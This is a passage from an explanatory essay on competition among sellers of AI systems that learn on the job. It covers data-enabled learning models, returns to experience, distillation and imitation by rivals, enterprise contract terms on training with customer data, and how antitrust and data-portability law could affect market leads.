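Economists model this kind of race as data-enabled learning, in which a company improves its product with data from its own customers, which helps it attract more customers and more data. Hagiu and Wright (2020) distinguish two forms in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*. Google Maps learns across users, because each driver's speed improves the traffic predictions for everybody. A smart thermostat learns within one user, because one household's preferred temperature doesn't help predict another's.

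An AI claims handler would learn some things that are useful to every insurer and others that are useful to only one. If it learned to recognize a forged invoice while working for one insurer, it could use that skill at all of them, so the AI seller with the most customers would learn the most. If it learned which garages that insurer trusts, only that insurer would benefit, and the insurer would lose this knowledge if it switched to another seller.

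In the model, two sellers compete for the same customers year after year. Each seller's prospects come down to one number:

total = s + (1 − β) × [f(N) + β·f(N+1) + β²·f(N+2) + …]

Here s is what the product is worth to a customer without any learning, N is how many years of customers the seller has already learned from, and f(N) is the value that this learning adds. β is again what a dollar next year is worth today. The part after the plus sign is a weighted average of the value that learning adds this year and in each later year, if the seller wins every year. If the two sellers have equal costs, the one with the higher total wins all the customers every year.

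A leader therefore stays ahead if its learning is worth more over the whole future, and having more data today does not guarantee that. Suppose an established seller has learned all it can, which makes each claim it handles worth $10 more to an insurer. A newcomer's learning adds nothing in its first year, $6 in its second and $12 from the third year on. If β is 0.9, the newcomer's average is $10.26, and it takes the market from the first day by charging much less until its system has caught up. If β is 0.8, its average is $8.64, and the established seller keeps every customer. If the sellers have identical products and learning curves, the one with more experience stays ahead permanently.

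This result supports part of Patel's argument and part of Sutskever's. A first learner with a head start would keep its customers against a rival with the same technology, but a later learner with a better method could still overtake it. The model assumes that both sellers know how fast the other will learn and can survive losses in the meantime. In practice, the newcomer has to persuade investors that the $12 will come.

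Customers don't necessarily benefit when the leading seller learns more. In the model, the leader charges just enough to leave customers indifferent between it and the second seller, so how well they do depends on how good the second seller's offer is. When the leader improves further, it raises its price to match. Buyers would therefore gain more from a stronger second seller than from further improvement in the leader.

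Learning within one customer and learning across customers lead to the same winner but different profits. With learning within one customer, an insurer that knows it will be locked in demands a lower price at the start, so the winner earns less. With learning across customers, a single insurer's choice makes almost no difference, so no insurer gets compensation for strengthening the leader. According to the formulas, when β is 0.9 and the race is close enough for the loser to keep offering subsidies, the winner's profit is ten times as high with learning across customers as with learning within one customer.

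A product that learns in both ways also gives customers a reason to choose the same seller as each other. An insurer that expects to keep a system for years wants the one that most other insurers will be teaching. If insurers all expect the established seller to win, that seller can keep the market even when a newcomer would have served them better.

*The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (2019) gives another reason to take small leads seriously. It simulated firms that compete while they learn, and found that even a small data advantage led to a large difference in market share, because the slightly worse firm loses users and therefore the data it needs to improve. Earlier research on learning without competition had found that a little extra data hardly affected the eventual result.

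### How much extra experience is worth

How long a lead lasts depends on how quickly the benefits of experience run out. A common pattern in machine learning is a power law:

error rate = A × n^(−b)

where n is the amount of experience, A is the starting error rate, and b says how fast errors fall.

| b | Cut in errors from ten times the experience | Experience needed to halve the errors |
|---|---|---|
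| 0.1 | 21% | 1,024 times as much |
| 0.3 | 50% | 10 times as much |
| 0.5 | 68% | 4 times as much |

Nobody has measured b for a system that learns on the job. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error in pre-training fell as the amount of text grew, in proportion to that amount raised to a power of about −0.1, but predicting the next word is a different skill from handling claims.

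Suppose a seller that has handled a million claims gets 5% of them wrong, and each mistake costs the insurer $100. A rival that has handled ten million gets 4% wrong if b is 0.1, saving the insurer about $1 a claim, or 2.5% wrong if b is 0.3, saving about $2.50. The more experienced seller can charge that much more. If the price of handling a claim is $10, this is a good profit, but the less experienced seller could make up the difference if its computing costs were lower.

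The advantage of starting earlier shrinks over time. If two sellers each handle a million claims a month and one starts nine months earlier, the earlier seller has ten times as much experience when its rival finishes its first month. After the rival has been in business for three years, the earlier seller has only 1.25 times as much experience and, at b = 0.3, makes about 6% fewer mistakes. A leader that always has ten times as many customers keeps its error rate at half its rival's, but the value of that advantage also falls, from $2.50 a claim to about 63 cents once both have a hundred times more experience.

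Patel expects this pattern. He thinks the first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a great deal from their work and the next 1,000 would learn less, and he doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. With b at 0.3, going from one consultant to 1,000 would cut errors by 87%. Adding another 1,000 would cut the remaining errors by 19%, and adding the millionth consultant would cut the errors left by then by 0.00003%.

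Rare cases are the main exception. Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, give the example of Mobileye, whose systems help drivers avoid collisions. Reaching 90% accuracy takes a moderate amount of driving, and reaching 99% or 99.99% takes far more. Those last improvements may be worth the most, because nobody will let a car drive itself at 90% accuracy. Similarly, if a regulator let an AI settle claims unsupervised only when its error rate was below 1%, a seller at 0.9% could dismiss its human checkers, while a seller at 1.1% would still have to pay for them. If checking cost $6 per claim, that small difference in skill would matter more than the large one in the earlier example.

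More efficient learning could help either newcomers or established companies. A newcomer whose AI learned as well as a person would need far fewer claims to make it useful, so the leader's data would be less of a barrier. But *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) points out that the same improvement can be worth more to a company that already has many users, because a 5% increase in use brings in more money on a large customer base than on a small one.

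### How rivals catch up

A competitor may not need to repeat the learning if it can copy the result. In distillation, it sends the leader's system many claims and trains its own model on the answers. It gets many of the leader's conclusions without spending years making the mistakes the leader learned from. Nadella expects ordinary companies to do this to make smaller, cheaper versions of powerful models, according to The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026).

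Sellers try to prevent distillation. OpenAI's *Business terms* prohibit extracting its models and using their output to develop competing ones, with some exceptions. But a customer collecting answers to train a competing model is hard to detect if its questions look ordinary. Distillation can copy only what a model's answers reveal. If an AI learned to settle claims faster by assigning work differently behind the scenes, an outsider could not work out how from the settlement letters. Hagiu and Wright make a similar point about a call centre that learns which calls to give its most experienced staff.

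Employees take ideas with them when they change jobs. In the Microsoft interview, the analyst Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that Meta had spent more than $20 billion on AI talent and that Anthropic had hired an entire reasoning team from Google. *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab lost several executives to OpenAI before it released its first model. Someone who had worked on a human-level learner would know which of the fifty plausible approaches had succeeded, even if she took no files.

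Sutskever thinks a release would help competitors even without leaks. They wouldn't be sure how the new system worked, but they would know that something different was possible and would try to figure it out. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, is a fair precedent. OpenAI released it in September 2024 and kept most of the method secret. Four months later, the Chinese lab DeepSeek published a comparable model and explained how it had trained it.

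Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, limit what a leader can charge. The best of them come from Chinese labs and are some months behind the leading models. Vercel, which routes developers' requests to different AI models, told Fortune that open models accounted for 29% of the traffic through its service, Nolan reports. Nadella thinks there will always be a fairly capable open model. He says the companies that make leading models may suffer a "winner's curse", because after hard and expensive work they are "one copy away" from the result becoming a commodity.

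Unlike a model downloaded today, a downloaded AI that learns on the job might include the method of learning but lack the experience the leader had gained from working for customers since the release. Open weights would remove most of the leader's advantage if the method is the valuable part, but if the experience is, the downloader would still have to find customers willing to let an inexperienced system learn on their work.

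### What is harder to copy

Computing power protects a leader more in deployment than in research. Sutskever points out that AlexNet needed only two graphics chips and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. A small lab could therefore discover how to build an AI that learns as well as people, or reproduce somebody else's discovery, but it couldn't serve a million customers with 64 chips. Sutskever says that computing becomes one of the big differentiators when everyone uses the same approach. A large lab that adopted the method a few months late could still win more of the market than the inventor.

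*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) names data and talent as the other key inputs for foundation models, the large general models on which companies build products. Some data is easy to replace. Hagiu and Wright note that spam filters have dozens of makers, partly because examples of spam are easy to get. Data about how people do a particular job can be much harder to get. Hagiu and Wright also quote the founder of x.ai, a start-up whose software arranged meetings by email. Asked whether Google's enormous store of calendars and messages was a threat, he said that Google had no data at all for his purpose, because nothing in that store recorded how a person responds when a machine proposes a time.

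The scarce resource for a human-level learner would be access to workplaces. In the earlier example, a thousand instances gathered fifty years' worth of experience with claims in 18 days. A rival that got the same technology a year later could do the same in 18 days if enough insurers gave it access. So a lead should be short-lived in work where rivals can gather the same experience quickly. It should last longer in litigation, where a rival has to wait 18 months for its first rulings however many instances it runs. Litigation is one of the specialties Sutskever picked, and his argument is much stronger there than in claims handling or bookkeeping.

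Companies with many products may also find access easier. Hovenkamp describes how data from one AI product can improve a firm's others. A popular email program, for example, could help the same company build a better scheduling agent. This gives broad companies an advantage over specialists, contrary to what Sutskever expects.

Certification gives the first seller another advantage. If a state requires several hundred supervised cases before an AI can prescribe on its own, as Utah's acne pilot does, a second seller must find a doctor and several hundred patients before it can compete. The delay is weeks for acne and could be years for a rare disease. Hospitals may also prefer a system with a long record, even after the law treats both sellers alike.

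But customers have reasons not to trust a single supplier with everything. Nolan reports that the US government's decision to block access to Anthropic's Fable 5 models in 2026 led companies to consider spreading their work over several suppliers. A customer that depended on one learner for all its claims, invoices and legal work would have even more to lose. Some buyers would pay to keep giving work to a second-best system, which would provide the experience it needs to remain competitive.

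The most durable advantage may be what a system knows about an individual customer. How easily the customer could take that knowledge to a competitor depends on how the system stores it. Notes are text, so another company's model can read them, although it may not use them as well. Learned weights fit only one model, so a LoRA correction, the small set of numbers that adapts a model to one firm, is useless to a competitor with a different network. The choice between better notes and learning in the weights would therefore affect how much sellers could charge, as well as what their systems could do.

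### The lead among today's models

No lab kept a clear lead in 2026. OpenAI's September score on ARC-AGI-3 was far above July's best score, but Google had nearly matched it by December. By then, Anthropic led on the harder version of the test, where models keep only their own notes. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first overall and OpenAI's newest model second.

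Patel had described the same thing a year earlier, when the three leading labs were changing places every month or so. He noted that people had predicted that chat users' data or synthetic training data would give a lab a runaway lead, but neither had. He suspects that staff moves, rumours and reverse engineering have kept the labs close together.

The market for coding tools changed just as fast. Dylan Patel estimated that GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, had nearly the whole market at the end of 2024, with revenue of about $500 million a year. Within a year the market had grown to $5 or $6 billion and Copilot's share had dropped below a quarter, despite its large head start and the many programmers who used it every day.

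Close competition hasn't eliminated profits on running the models, though. According to Dylan Patel, Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from well below 40% to more than 60% during 2025, even as more companies released good models. That margin excludes the cost of research and training, but it shows that several sellers can repeatedly overtake each other and all charge well above running costs, at least while demand exceeds what their chips can produce.

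The evidence on imitation would probably carry over to models that learn on the job, because engineers will still change employers and labs will still study each other's products. If the first such model is built by improving known methods, other labs should have something similar within months.

The evidence against self-reinforcing leads is much weaker, because the advantage that worries Patel has hardly had a chance to appear. A model with frozen weights doesn't learn from the work it does, so a lab that loses first place loses some sales without missing out on experience. Labs can train later versions on logged sessions, but their business contracts mostly prevent them from using the most valuable ones. Ratings from chat users are a poor substitute for watching an insurer settle ten thousand claims and finding out which decisions were wrong.

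Internet search is an older example of a product that learns from use, and Google has led it for more than twenty years. Hagiu and Wright think Google probably benefits from customers' expectations as well as from data, even though anyone can switch to Bing for free. But Google also paid billions of dollars a year to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, so we can't tell from its success how strong the data advantage was by itself.

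Schrepel and Pentland (2025), in *Competition between AI foundation models*, describe current competition as strong but warn that a handful of companies could still freeze the market later. On the evidence so far, a company that invents the learner would probably keep its technical lead for months but could keep its customers for much longer, particularly in fields where experience accumulates slowly. Patel's outcome, with one company in every job, would require the inventor to have a long period without rivals and enough chips to take advantage of that time.

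### Whether a firm's know-how stays its own

Companies that buy AI have their own advantages to protect. Suppose a car insurer saves $30 a policy because it spots fraud better than its competitors. On a million policies, that is $30 million a year. If its AI supplier learned the method and used it for every insurer, they would all save the $30, competition would force them to pass most of it on to drivers, and the first insurer's extra profit would disappear.

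In return, the insurer would get lessons the system had learned from the others. This trade is worst for the best insurer, which gives up the most and learns the least, so it has a reason to stay out. If it does, the next best has less to gain from joining, and the pool could end up with mainly the weaker firms' habits. A supplier might have to pay the best insurer to take part, as some companies give famous customers discounts.

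Nadella wrote about this concern in a July 2026 essay, *Reverse Information Paradox*. He started from a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A buyer can't judge what a piece of information is worth before seeing it, but after seeing it no longer needs to pay for it. Nadella argued that with AI, the buyer gives information away. When a company bought a copy of Word in the past, he wrote, the vendor learned nothing about the contracts the company wrote with it. Now a customer pays for AI and must also reveal its own knowledge to get good answers.

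According to the trade site PPC Land, Nadella thinks a company's knowledge escapes through prompts, through the way agents use tools, and especially through corrections. After a claims handler has overruled the AI a hundred times, her corrections together come close to describing her judgement. Nadella wants companies to keep their own records of this material and their own tests of good work, so that they could switch models and check whether anything got worse.

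Other executives agree with him. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, said his customers were privately "livid" with their AI suppliers. Nolan points out that Microsoft and Palantir both sell what their chief executives recommend. Nadella explained in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* that Microsoft has also built models that businesses can license and keep improving. PPC Land adds that the essay cites no measurement of how much knowledge leaks and doesn't explain how a small company without engineers could follow the advice.

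When companies keep their systems' lessons private, each system has less to learn from and makes more mistakes. Under the power law, if one insurer has a fiftieth of all the claims, a system that learned only from those would make about 1.5 times as many mistakes as one that learned from every insurer's claims when b is 0.1, and 3.2 times as many when b is 0.3. That assumes other insurers' claims are as informative as its own, which they often won't be, so an insurer with an unusual business might lose very little by learning only from its own claims.

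Much of what makes a firm successful, such as an insurer's licence, capital and customers' trust, wouldn't leak to rivals through a model. But companies whose main asset is being better than others at some kind of office work, such as consultants and specialist law firms, have good reason to be careful about what a model learns from them.

### Enterprise contracts

Standard business contracts already forbid much of what Nadella fears. Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 give customers the rights to the outputs and state that the company "may not train models on Customer Content from Services", according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. A 2024 copy of OpenAI's business terms contains a similar promise not to use customer content to develop or improve its services. The August 2026 version still lets customers own all their output, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*.

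The contractual protection has gaps. PPC Land reports that Anthropic's rule for data from the marketing-software company HubSpot has exceptions for customers who send feedback or join a training programme. Nadella complains that suppliers reserve the right to learn from data about how customers use a product, and a promise about "content" may not cover that data. Consumer accounts usually have weaker terms, so an employee who pastes a difficult claim into her personal chatbot may give away information that her employer's contract would have protected.

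Customers notice these clauses. On July 1, 2026, HubSpot published new terms for a feature that would have added customers' contact data to a shared commercial dataset. It withdrew the terms four days later, after customers asked how they fit with a separate setting for AI training. Reddit's advertising terms include a commitment that its AI suppliers won't train on advertisers' material.

Restrictions on customers are often stricter. Anthropic has barred customers from using its services to build a competing product or train a competing model without approval, and OpenAI has a similar ban. An insurer can therefore own all the answers it gets but not be free to use them as it likes. If it trained a small model on 100,000 of those answers and cancelled its subscription, lawyers could argue over whether the small model competed with the supplier's.

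All these terms suit models whose weights stay fixed during use. A system that adjusted its weights while handling an insurer's claims would be training on customer content, so Anthropic's promise, read literally, would rule it out, even if only that insurer used the result. Sellers of learning systems will have to ask for new permissions. The insurer will be in a much better position to negotiate before the system has learned its business, so it should settle beforehand whether what its copy learns may be used elsewhere, who may keep that copy after the contract ends, and whether the supplier must delete it.

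### What the law could change

Competition authorities could require a leader to share data with its rivals. A US judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, and in 2025 ordered it to share some search data with competitors. *Layered Data Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) uses the Google case to argue that the power to shape who gets future data is becoming more important relative to owning a large dataset. On this view, a one-time transfer of old claims would help a rival little if the leader's system kept receiving most of the new ones. Radsch also thinks regulators miss harm when they look at one market at a time.

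Forcing the leader to share its data can hurt customers. Hagiu and Wright show that a newcomer that expects to receive the data soon has less reason to charge low prices to gain experience, so customers may pay more in the meantime. Suppose the newcomer would have undercut the leader by $3 a claim. If it will get the same knowledge free by law next year, it can save the $3 and wait. Customers gain later, when the newcomer has caught up, but in some cases their early loss is larger. This is most likely when the newcomer has a better product and was already close to winning.

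People also disagree about whether regulators need to act. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, a 2025 paper from the Mercatus Center, argues that developers can buy or freely download enough training data and that access to it isn't currently a barrier. That seems right for the text used in pre-training. It is much less convincing for data that nobody sells, such as a record of how an insurer's best people work.

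Portability rules would address lock-in directly. European privacy law lets individuals move personal data they have provided between services, but this doesn't help a company move its AI's memory. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, is closer to what an insurer needs. It requires cloud providers to let business customers move their data to a competitor, and is due to ban switching charges from January 2027. But it exempts providers' trade secrets, and a seller could well claim that learned weights are trade secrets.

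Even a right to the weights would be of limited use, because another company's model couldn't use them. Customers would benefit more from a right to the notes, the corrections and the record of past decisions in a readable form, along with permission to use the old system's answers to train its replacement. In the previous section's example, teaching a new system cost $40,000, which let the current seller charge up to $2 more per claim. If these materials cut that cost to $10,000, the seller could charge only up to 50 cents more.
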